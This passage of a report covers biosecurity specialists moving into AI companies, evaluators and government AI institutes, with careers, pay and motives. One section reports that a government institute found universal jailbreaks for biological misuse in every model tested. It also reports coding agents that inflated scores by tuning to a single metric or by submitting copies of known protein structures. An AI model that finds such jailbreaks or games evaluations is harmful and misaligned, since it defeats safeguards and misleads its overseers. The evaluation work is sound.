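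Her government posts covered many kinds of weapons, so Chris Bakerlee would probably have left her out of his count of about 160 people. If she is typical of OpenAI's recruits, the company recruits more from the much larger national-security workforce than from the fellowship network. One career isn't enough to establish that, but OpenAI's advertisement for a red teamer with long CBRN experience also supports it.

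Arnett's place on the committee also shows that a specialist can join a company and still do some public work. The committee studies how to prepare for new biological agents that AI might help someone create.

### Straight from academic biology

Some people who now do biosecurity work for technology companies had not worked in the field before. Bruce Wittmann earned his doctorate in bioengineering at Caltech, where he combined machine learning with laboratory experiments to engineer proteins. He is now a principal applied scientist at Microsoft, working on protein engineering, molecular biology and biosecurity, according to the National Academies, where he sits on a committee.

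Wittmann's best-known project concerns firms that sell made-to-order DNA and compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous agents. AI design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that may do the same job, and the comparison may miss it. Wittmann led research across several organisations to measure this weakness, and helped develop and deploy better screening. Microsoft Research dates a first version of the work to December 2024 and its publication in the journal *Science* to October 2025.

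Gopal, who came to the issue through biosecurity, had warned NIST of the same danger with her co-authors in February 2024. He came to it through protein engineering, and his biography lists no health-security centre, nonprofit or government office that he left to join Microsoft. His career suggests that Microsoft gained a part-time biosecurity specialist without taking anyone from the field.

A biology degree does not reliably indicate what someone does at an AI company. Trenton Bricken, for example, has a Harvard doctorate in systems biology and works on Anthropic's alignment science team, according to a short profile on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. He is working on ways for Claude to check AI models automatically for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developers did not intend. Anyone counting life scientists at AI companies would include him, although his work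 has no evident connection with pathogens.

A search for virologists or former biosecurity fellows would miss Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and was one of Gopal's co-authors on the filtering study. His Oxford doctorate was in machine learning, although part of it modelled how public-health measures affected the spread of COVID-19. He has since left Anthropic, and announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, according to *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026).

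### Advising a company from another job

Jonas Sandbrink's path was much like Gopal's until he reached an AI company. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, describes him as an Oxford researcher with an undergraduate degree in medical sciences. He began with vaccine technology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, then moved to the security risks of new technologies. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, consulted for NTI's biology programme and held the same two fellowships as Gopal. He was later a biological security adviser at the UK Cabinet Office and a biosecurity adviser for Google DeepMind.

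His profile describes both advisory posts in the past tense and his doctoral studies at Oxford in the present. It gives no dates for the posts, so he could as easily have moved from industry to government as the other way round, or the posts may have overlapped. He may have worked for Google DeepMind for a few days or full-time for a year. The profile lists no later post.

Sandbrink, who was advising Google DeepMind, had already published a 2023 paper that separated the risks of language models from those of specialised biological design tools. The SecureBio letter relied on it for the claims that a chatbot could tutor an unskilled person through laboratory work much as an experienced scientist would, and might do so without a scientist's moral objections.

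An arrangement like his may take only some of a specialist's hours away from the field, whereas a staff job takes the whole week. Companies can also make such arrangements with entire organisations. Google DeepMind (2026) counted more than 15 partnerships over the previous twelve months with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups, which aimed to prevent misuse of its models and to detect outbreaks and respond to them quickly. None of these partnerships requires anyone to change employer, but a partner's staff may spend a large part of their week on a company's questions.

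### Contracts, and the sale of Gryphon Scientific

In 2023, AI companies could get biological expertise most quickly from consultancies. Anthropic was the first to approach Gryphon Scientific, but the firm was soon working for several developers at once, whom Casagrande described as the makers of "leading (and niche)" language models. Besides red teaming, his staff were writing tests that developers could run repeatedly and drafting biosecurity policies for the models. Unlike biologists employed by a single developer, they could use what they learned from one developer's model in their work for the next client, as far as their contracts allowed.

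Gryphon Scientific had been in business since 2005, working mostly for government. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health commissioned it to analyse the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, on potential pandemic pathogens, according to *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* on the website of the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report. Gryphon also recruited from the same network as other employers in the field. TIME's author page for Dan Greene describes him as a senior analyst at Gryphon who had been a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and a Johns Hopkins biosecurity fellow.

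On 29 April 2024 Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and planners would join Deloitte's consulting arm.

The announcement praised Gryphon's understanding of how AI changes biological and chemical threats, but it was addressed mainly to federal agencies. It quoted the Deloitte executives who ran the firm's federal health business and its wider government practice, and it named no AI company as a client. Gryphon's leaders would help develop AI applications in health through a unit called the Federal Health AI Accelerator. One of the few teams that had tested language models for biological risk thus joined a very large consultancy, apparently more because of public health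 contracts than AI testing.

Less is on record about where Gryphon's senior people went. Deloitte promised that Gryphon's "leadership and key professionals" would join, but the only person it named from Gryphon was Rocco Casagrande, the founder and executive chairman. He said in the announcement that the team would continue its mission "together with Deloitte". Pandora Report says that Gryphon is continuing and expanding its work within Deloitte Consulting, and lists Casagrande as the contact for its old reports. That suggests he moved too, although it doesn't give his job title. Some of the senior staff may have gone elsewhere, including to AI companies.

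Deloitte continued to test AI models, including Mythos 5. Some of the red teamers on its panel for that model probably came from Gryphon, because Gryphon specialized in biological risk, but neither Anthropic nor Deloitte has named the panel's members.

In a count of moves, the sale would look like a large departure from a specialist firm, because an entire team changed employer on the same day. But the team's members may have kept doing much the same work for many of the same clients.

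### Fellowships and career changes

Gopal and Sandbrink both held the Johns Hopkins and Council on Strategic Risks fellowships, but two careers are weak evidence that these programmes lead to AI companies. The fellowships were the field's usual training routes, so many of its rising professionals would have held one or both whatever they did next. At most, the fellowships may have introduced Gopal and Sandbrink to people who were starting to work on AI.

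Programmes in AI safety are more directly connected to the companies. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays newcomers to do research under its supervision, and according to its notice for the 2026 rounds, more than 40 per cent of the first group later joined its staff. But the programme covers AI safety in general, and the notice lists research areas ranging from the security of AI systems to the welfare of models, with no mention of biosecurity. The high rate shows that a company can recruit well through a fellowship, but not that any biologist has taken this path.

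Career changes from biology are easier to find among the outside evaluators, the nonprofits and consultancies that test models for companies and governments. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, describes one in its mentor profile *Jasper Gotting*. Jasper Götting earned a doctorate in virology at Hannover Medical School, then worked on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, as a research fellow at the nonprofit Convergent Research. He is now head of AI research at SecureBio, which lists him as first author of the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), the exam on which Mythos 5 outscored the experts.

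Götting and Gopal both worked on physical defences, one of the field's smallest specialities, before they turned to AI. Götting's profile lists no job at an AI company, but AI companies use his exam. He now also trains others to move from biosecurity into AI.

Pivotal, an organisation known for its AI safety fellowships, opened its first biodefence fellowship in 2026. It offers nine weeks of research in London and a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. Its mentors include people from SecureBio, Coefficient Giving and the think tank CLTR. Fellows can work on protective equipment, early detection, medical countermeasures or the intersection of AI and biology. The fellowship is open to any adult who is serious about the work. It is too early to know where the first fellows will find jobs.

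### The documented cases

The table lists the cases described above. Where nobody has published the date of a move, the table gives the latest date by which it must have happened, or no date.

| Who | From | To | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anjali Gopal | Johns Hopkins and Council on Strategic Risks fellowships, then MIT and SecureBio | Anthropic | Between February 2024 and August 2025 | GCSP; Esvelt and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
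| Samantha Arnett | US intelligence, defence and diplomatic posts | OpenAI | Not stated | National Academies |
| Bruce Wittmann | Protein engineering at Caltech | Microsoft | By October 2025 | National Academies; Microsoft Research |
| Trenton Bricken | Systems biology at Harvard | Anthropic, in alignment research | Not stated | The Transmitter |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Oxford, the same two fellowships as Gopal, NTI | Google DeepMind, as an adviser | Not stated | European Leadership Network |
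| Gryphon Scientific | Independent consultancy | Anthropic and other developers, under contract | From February 2023 | Casagrande |
| Gryphon's staff | Gryphon Scientific | Deloitte | April 2024 | Deloitte |
| Jasper Götting | Air disinfection research at Convergent Research | SecureBio, an outside evaluator | By 2025 | MATS; SecureBio |

The rows can't be meaningfully added up because they describe different kinds of cases. One is an entire firm that sold its time, another is a man who gave advice while he was at Oxford, and Bricken is included only to show why a biology degree proves little. Gopal is the only person in the table shown to have left the narrow biosecurity field for a job at an AI company. Such moves rarely leave a full public record, so the table is weak evidence of how often they happen.

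### Who is missing

Public profiles go out of date. GCSP still describes Gopal as a research scientist at MIT. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI still lists Rocco Casagrande's employer as Gryphon, and TIME does the same for Dan Greene. Outdated profiles can hide specialists who have joined a company, or show people such as Sharma at a company they have left.

The Johns Hopkins fellowship lists have a similar weakness. They give each fellow's employer at the time of admission, so a fellow who joins an AI company two years later is still listed under the old employer. The absence of AI companies from the three latest lists is therefore weak evidence of where those fellows work now.

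Contract work is the largest gap in the public record, and it may well involve more people than staff jobs do. OpenAI wrote that it had consulted outside experts, including bioterrorism specialists and academic researchers, at every stage of its work on biology. Biologists also checked OpenAI's test data and probed Anthropic's early models. Hardly any of these people mention the work in a public profile, and some have probably signed agreements not to discuss it.

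The people in the table have a reason to be visible, since they publish papers, mentor students or speak at conferences. Arnett's career is public in detail because she sits on a committee for which the National Academies publishes members' biographies and some of their shareholdings and consultancies. Colleagues who read suspicious customers' messages may be dealing with state weapons programmes, so they have good reason to stay off the internet. People who come from intelligence work are often cautious in the same way. Any list of this kind will therefore overrepresent researchers relative to investigators.

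The table will also favour companies whose staff write and speak in public. Meta is not in it, but may still employ biosecurity specialists.

Specialists also leave their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI companies. Jaime Yassif, who had managed Open Philanthropy's early biosecurity grants, stepped down as head of NTI's biology programme at the end of 2025. NTI lists her with the firm Technology Governance Solutions and says she stayed on for a time as a consultant. A count of only the moves to AI companies would miss departures like hers, so it could not show whether the companies have raised the field's normal turnover or only taken a share of it.

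## Whom have government AI institutes hired?

Governments began hiring people to test AI models for biological risk at about the same time as AI companies did. The British and American teams do much the same work as company biologists, but they report to ministers and security officials as well as to the developers. The British team has hired from the small biosecurity field, from outside it, and from elsewhere in government. Much less is public about the American team, and its most detailed job advertisement suited mainly people who already had some connection to government.

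### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its article *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The article reports chemical and biological tests of leading models, so biology was part of the programme early on.

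The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team, known as Chem-Bio, now measures what AI models can do in both fields, studies how someone might use the models to cause harm, and looks for weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards. The team gives its findings directly to the companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

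The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and SecureBio sent its advice to NIST in early 2024. In June 2025, NIST (2025) told its staff that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

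Biology remains in the centre's remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Companies take part voluntarily. The centre is also supposed to coordinate its tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which hold much of the federal government's knowledge of biological weapons.

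### The British team

The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, an undated job advertisement, gives the size of the institute's Chem-Bio team as "around 20 people". Its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed to applicants on 6 September 2026, describes a team of virologists and bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, officials with long experience of chemical and biological policy, and some generalists. The behavioural scientists are presumably there because uplift trials are experiments on people. The institute expected the range and complexity of the team's evaluations to grow enormously over the following year, so the team may soon exceed 20 people, if it hasn't already.

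The virologist's job was to help design tests, interpret the results and explain them to senior officials. This included separating scientifically meaningful answers from those that merely sounded plausible, which AI companies also want their biologists to do. Candidates needed a doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related subject, or equivalent practical experience. They didn't have to be machine-learning researchers, but they had to know enough about AI to argue with them.

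The institute wanted someone who had already assessed how others might misuse a new technology, could tell a theoretical risk from a practical one, and understood the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. Such a person would probably come from the small biosecurity field or from the government laboratories that do similar work. Anthropic, by contrast, did not require a background in biosecurity for its 2025 research post.

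A second post, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, closed on the same day but did not require previous work in biosecurity. The job was to study specialised AI tools, such as those that design proteins, and to find out whether good results on a computer lead to anything that works in a laboratory. Applicants needed hands-on experience with such tools, practical machine-learning skills and enough biology to judge whether a test was scientifically sound. Knowledge of virology was a bonus. A protein engineer with a career like Bruce Wittmann's before he joined Microsoft would have fitted well.

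Applicants for the leadership post had to have led research on the overlap between AI and biological or chemical security, and to have worked successfully with government experts and with industry. A background in machine learning, biology or chemistry was desirable but not required. Few people could have met the essential criteria, because the field was only a few years old, and many of those who did would already have been working for an AI company, an outside evaluator or the institute itself.

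Security vetting further limits whom the institute can hire. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to people who see no suitable vacancy, makes every Chem-Bio post conditional on Developed Vetting, the British clearance for regular access to top-secret material. The institute sponsors new staff for vetting, so they need not already hold the clearance. But they must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years, and the virologist's advertisement gave the usual requirement as around ten years. An American who had spent her career at the Johns Hopkins centre would normally be ineligible.

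The virologist also had to be available for at least nine days a fortnight. That rules out advising while employed elsewhere, as Jonas Sandbrink seems to have done for Google DeepMind. The institute can still buy some expertise, since the team's leaders also manage research that outside groups do for it.

### What the team has published

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the latest released in October 2025. In one uplift trial, people without expertise wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. Some used leading AI models and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

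When the odds of success are 4.7 times as high, the chance of success rises by a smaller factor. If one in five people with only the internet had succeeded, slightly more than half of those with a model would have. The effect is still large, and would be substantial even at the lower end of the interval. Like Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, though, the experiment measured what people could write down.

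The team also scores laboratory protocols that models write on their own. Scores are out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Because a language model does the scoring, the team had some of the protocols carried out in the laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. In separate internal studies, novices with access to a model completed difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Consulting the model may not explain that difference, because careful people may both ask more questions and make fewer mistakes.

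Another set of questions tested whether models could work out why an experiment had failed. Human experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83 per cent. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model the team tested could do so.

The comparison depends on who counts as an expert. For its wider set of more than 280 biology questions, the institute drew its human baseline from people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone from a policy post might do worse on a question about laboratory technique than someone who works in a lab every day. If many of the test-takers came from policy, the models would look somewhat better by comparison, though probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

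The institute also tries to break the companies' safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested. An expert took ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute cautioned that these times do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them. Its security researchers can time a jailbreak without knowing any biology, but they need a biologist to assess the answers.

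*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better view of what biologists add. Some developers of specialised biology tools keep the code private, partly to prevent misuse, but still publish a paper describing how the tool works. The study tested whether general-purpose AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from these descriptions. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, the original training data, and either the paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

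The four agents all roughly matched a private tool for designing molecules, at an average cost of less than $13 an attempt. Their results varied more on ProteinMPNN, a public tool that chooses an amino acid sequence to fit a given protein shape. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent of the original's score with the full paper and 101 per cent with only the abstract, while the weakest agent averaged 76.7 and 67.9 per cent. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attributed the scores above 100 per cent to the agent tuning its tool for that one measure, and did not think it had built a better tool overall. They also found moderate evidence that some agents remembered parts of the published tools from training.

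The third tool, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures and was the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent, but only by submitting a table of known structures. Between 86 and 98 per cent of its proteins were near copies of entries in the public database. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60 per cent in its best two attempts. In each, at least 99 of the 100 structures contained no beta sheet, one of the two common folding patterns in proteins, whereas 98 of the original tool's 100 structures contained one. It may be easier to score well with proteins that have no sheets. Judging by the scores alone, a reader would count one complete success and one partial success, and both conclusions would be wrong or doubtful.

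The finding matters for policy because keeping code private is one of the few ways to control who uses a dangerous biology tool. However, the rebuilt tools were small, and no agent clearly reproduced the complex one.

Seven of the study's eleven authors worked at the institute and four at SecureBio, including Jasper Götting. The institute and SecureBio, one of the main outside evaluators, thus work on projects together as well as hiring from the same labour market.

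### The American centre

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists a chemical and biological team among the centre's six. The team evaluates AI systems that predict and design biological molecules, writes benchmarks to track their progress, and runs tests to assess the systems' implications for national security. NIST describes the centre's teams as small but gives no numbers. None of the six was hiring at the time. The chemical and biological team may have been fully staffed, or the centre may have lacked the money or permission to expand it.

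An earlier, undated NIST advertisement, from when the centre could hire, was for a biologist. It uses the name CAISI, so it dates from between June 2025 and September 2026. The biologist would design and run national-security tests of large language models and other AI systems, and could also lead other parts of the team's work. Much of the job would be to represent the team in working groups with other federal agencies, agree with them on how to test models, share results, and build a network of scientists and security officials to define which abilities were worth measuring.

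Applicants needed a degree in biology or a related subject and a year of fairly senior experience testing AI systems for chemical and biological security. Those applying at the higher of the two grades had to have led such work independently. Applicants could have gained this experience only at the AI companies, outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Deloitte, a few government laboratories, or the two institutes.

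Applicants also needed a current clearance for top-secret intelligence, because the work required immediate access to it. Britain's institute will wait while a new virologist is vetted, but the American centre would not. Together, the two conditions exclude most academic biologists and nearly everyone in the small biosecurity field who works at a university or nonprofit, and favour people from federal agencies, national laboratories and defence contractors.

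The centre requires clearance even though it leads unclassified tests. A plausible reason is that classified intelligence covers the plans of hostile groups, the part of a threat model that company biologists know least about. A biologist who can read that intelligence can better judge whether a model helps with a step that a real group is stuck on.

The White House's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins centre soon after the 2025 reorganisation, argued that for biosecurity tests the agencies should look for AI experts who know biology or biologists who know AI, and avoid generalists. It also advised the government centre to concentrate on pandemic-scale risks and not to copy the companies' dozens of costly tests. A narrow focus is sensible for a small team, even if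 one would set the threshold elsewhere.

It is unclear what happened to the staff after the reorganisation. The centre "has experienced departures", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that gave no numbers or names. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By August, Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Outside specialists therefore cannot see any biological findings from that period, whereas the British team's are at least partly public.

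Some of the remaining staff may be leaving the centre for the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Nobody named the three, so it isn't clear whether any of them works on biology. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

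### New recruits, old colleagues and people on loan

The British team includes people who were new to biosecurity. Before joining, its engineers, behavioural scientists and any biologists who came from machine learning were probably not among the roughly 160 professionals in Chris Bakerlee's count. A team of 20 would equal an eighth of his total, but only some of its members can have come from that group. The institute does not publish how many were new to the field.

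The institute also recruited from the small biosecurity field. One recent Johns Hopkins fellow came from the institute, and the team describes some of its members as biosecurity experts. This suggests that the institute competes with AI companies for some of the same people, though mainly within Britain because of the vetting rules.

The third source of hires is the government. The team's long-standing policy specialists most likely learned the subject in the ministries and agencies that dealt with chemical and biological weapons. For the virologist's post, the institute valued experience at the Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory Dstl, the health department and the UK Health Security Agency, as well as at AI companies. In its advertisement for a team leader, the institute said that it employed senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but it did not say that any of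 them were biologists.

Civil servants could take the leadership post temporarily on loan, and staff of certain arm's-length public bodies could take it on secondment, which means working for one organisation while remaining employed by another. Both needed their employer's agreement before applying. A civil servant and the two departments would then settle the terms of the loan, including the civil servant's grade on return, which matters to anyone who takes a more senior post at the institute and may have to go back to their old grade.

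A count of moves into the institute could treat a Dstl scientist on a two-year loan as a loss to defence research, even though she would return knowing how to test AI models. Her team would still have to manage without her or find a temporary replacement while she was away. A department that is short of specialists can refuse to lend them, whereas a think tank cannot block a move to an AI company. The institute has not published how many of the Chem-Bio team are on loan.

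Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was one of 44 academics who began secondments to UK government departments in October 2023, according to the University of Cambridge. She went to the Foreign Office, not the AI institute, to work on changes in the life sciences. Some people also join the institute on secondment, according to its 2026 advertisements.

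In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will recruit people who know both AI and biology. The lab has £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, use of their models and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will begin by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, so specialists who now test AI models could return to defensive work there. The lab plans to recruit technical staff from industry and universities, as the AI Security Institute did, and the two will probably compete for some of the same people.

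## Why do biosecurity specialists leave for AI work?

Specialists may take up AI work because it attracts them or because their old jobs got worse. AI employers advertise high salaries, access to unreleased models, and a say in how companies and governments handle those models. Meanwhile, the US government has lost much of its biosecurity staff since January 2025, and newcomers to biosecurity struggle to get a first job.

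Connecting any of this to a particular person's move is much harder. The public profiles of Anjali Gopal and Samantha Arnett list the jobs they held before joining Anthropic and OpenAI, but not why they left those jobs. The specialists who have explained their moves most fully work on AI outside the companies.

### What the jobs pay

Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), an advertisement for a job on its Safeguards team, lists a starting salary of $300,000. That is high even for the AI industry. Fast AI Jobs, which carried the advertisement, gives a median of $216,750 for research scientists, based on 122 posts with published salaries.

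OpenAI offered more for senior people. Its *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* post has an estimated base salary of $460,000, plus equity and, for eligible staff, bonuses. The post was open in January 2026, when *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) compared it with an Anthropic post for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives. The *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* job on OpenAI's preparedness team pays $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity.

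Governments pay less than AI companies. NIST advertised for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* at the American centre, then called CAISI, and required a current top-secret clearance. A copy of the notice dates from May 2026. Five months earlier, NIST (2025) had offered almost the same pay range to an AI research scientist at the centre, so biologists and AI researchers there earn about the same. NIST (2026) also advertised for a synthetic biologist in a laboratory group, which allows a comparison with the agency's pay for biologists outside AI.

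| Post | Date | Experience | Advertised salary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research lead on chemical and biological risk | January 2026 | Senior post | $460,000 and up, plus equity | OpenAI; Konrad |
| Anthropic, biological safety research scientist | July 2026 | Life-science doctorate or equivalent | $300,000–$405,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives | January 2026 | Doctorate in chemistry or similar | $245,000–$285,000 | Konrad |
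| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | Undated | At least eight years | $158,400–$320,000, plus equity | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute, virologist | Closed September 2026 | Doctorate or equivalent | £65,000–£145,000, plus pension | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI, lead biologist | May 2026 | Degree and a year of fairly senior specialist work | $121,785–$197,200 | NIST |
| NIST, synthetic biologist (not an AI post) | May 2026 | Lower grade than the CAISI post | $85,447–$133,142 | NIST |

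The table has no row for a health-security centre or a nonprofit, which is a serious gap because specialists from the small biosecurity field would most often be leaving those employers. For a rough sense of scale, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre between $1 million and $1.3 million a year for new hires, enough to pay about three scientists at the top of Anthropic's range.

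The minimum salary for Anthropic's scientist is about 50% higher than the maximum for CAISI's biologist and more than twice the maximum for the synthetic biologist. However, OpenAI's red teaming specialist could start at $158,400, near the middle of the CAISI range. Equity might change that comparison a great deal.

The British institute's top salary is about $190,000, at $1.30 to the pound. Nearly half of that is a technical allowance, which the institute adds to a base salary of £74,605 because civil service pay alone would not compete. It also pays 28.97 per cent of the base into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level, which narrows the pay gap a little. Many specialists also prefer London to San Francisco, or the reverse, whatever the salary.

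American government posts can also be insecure. NIST sought a scientist to test specialised biological AI models at the centre, offering an appointment that it could extend for up to four years. It warned that the scientist might have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless someone certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. Companies can also dismiss staff, but they offer higher pay in return for that risk.

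NIST advertised the lead biologist's post under a rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". It used the same wording for the synthetic biologist's post, so the wording doesn't prove that AI companies have hired most of the available candidates.

### Access and influence

A biologist who wants to know what the strongest models can do has good reason to work at an organization with special access to them. Anthropic's panels could test Mythos 5 with its refusals removed, which a university virologist with an ordinary subscription could not do.

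Biosecurity specialists can get early access to AI models at an AI company or at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's advertisement for a virologist promised access to several leading models before their release, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". The advertisement seems aimed at people who could earn more at a company but do not want a commercial employer.

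Companies promise specialists influence over AI models. Anthropic's scientist would work with the research, product and policy teams throughout a model's development and contribute to the published account of its risks. According to Konrad, OpenAI expected its research lead to "make decisive calls on technical trade-offs within the bio risk domain". OpenAI also sought a senior policy manager to work out how models should respond to requests about chemical synthesis or pathogen research, and where legitimate science ends. The policy manager would help write the rules that OpenAI's models follow, whereas someone at a think tank could spend a year on a report that no company adopts.

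The influence has limits, since more senior people at both companies make the final decisions. The institute has even less control, because it can only test a company's model and report what it finds, but it offers applicants "direct influence" on how governments and companies handle AI. All of these descriptions come from recruiters, so they show what employers think will attract specialists. A survey of those who accepted the jobs would be stronger evidence of why they moved.

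### The belief that AI now drives biological risk

Many specialists think AI has become central to their field. In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarised a workshop held that March at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with participants from government, the military, universities and industry. According to the summary, the overlap between AI and biology had gone from a new "boutique issue" two years earlier to "center stage".

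Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the think tank CLTR, is among the more worried. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. He argued that people routinely engineer materials stronger than anything in nature, and he saw no reason to think biology would be different. He was "deeply concerned" that AI could help even a state such as Russia make something worse than any natural disease.

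Seth Donoughe came to a similar view after 16 years as a research biologist, mostly studying how cells and organisms evolve and develop. In 2024 he joined SecureBio, where he led the group that tests AI models. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, he thought it plausible that people could engineer pathogens more harmful than any nature is likely to produce. Scientists have usually made new technology safe by trying it, failing and learning from the failure. He argued that this method is too dangerous here, because the world has no reliable way to respond quickly to a new disease.

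Donoughe also thought that AI might soon do nearly all the intellectual work of scientists. The prospect "does not bring me joy", he wrote, but scientists who dismissed the change could not help shape it. This reason for moving into AI work is unrelated to salary and would apply equally to jobs at companies, institutes and nonprofits.

Specialists disagree about how near the danger is. Participants at the Livermore workshop thought making a usable biological weapon would remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, because they would still have to store, transport and deliver the agent. Larger terrorist groups might manage it, but most prefer attacks that are immediately visible and easy to claim. Many participants considered new technology a net benefit for defence because it speeds up vaccine and drug development. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic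 Risks, told the Washington Post in August 2026 that "the ultimate fears are a ways out", leaving time to prepare.

Someone with Grant's view could still work on AI, to prepare for later models or to use current ones for defence. But people are probably more likely to leave a job they like if they hold the more urgent view.

### Specialists who did not join a company

Donoughe, who directed SecureBio's AI group, left for RAND in 2026. He wrote that he would happily have stayed and was leaving only because "complementary work needs doing". He wanted to prepare for the disruption that advanced AI might cause and to strengthen ties among the people who would have to respond. He thought SecureBio lacked the position and resources to do this alone, but he stayed on as a senior adviser to it.

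In the same post, his colleague Ben Mueller praised the biologists and engineers Donoughe had recruited, writing that all of them had "resisted the temptation" to join a biotechnology or AI company "in pursuit of riches". This is the most direct published claim that specialists have passed up better-paid work, but it comes from a leader celebrating his own team, who had an interest in presenting SecureBio as a place where people stay for the right reasons. Mueller did not name anyone who had received an offer or say how much more they could have earned.

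The claim is still believable, because SecureBio can offer much of what draws specialists to the companies. Its AI group works with all the leading AI companies and the major government AI agencies, according to Mueller. Its staff test models before release, and major developers use its ABC-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can carry out steps towards assembling viral DNA. A biologist there can see unreleased models and influence how companies test them without joining one. For that biologist, moving to a company would mainly mean higher pay and a closer view of decisions.

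AI work also happens outside AI companies. Mueller recalled that SecureBio's AI programme began in response to demand from the companies. Donoughe was a cell biologist until the programme hired him, so AI testing brought him into biosecurity rather than away from it. He then moved to another part of the field.

### The American government's losses

Some specialists' jobs in Washington disappeared. By the end of the Biden administration, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. They coordinated the federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and at times nobody at the White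 House worked solely on biosecurity.

The figures come from former officials who did not want to be named. They said the White House had relied instead on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject, and an Air Force doctor. A White House official did not answer questions about staffing, but said the administration's commitment to addressing these risks was "clear and ongoing".

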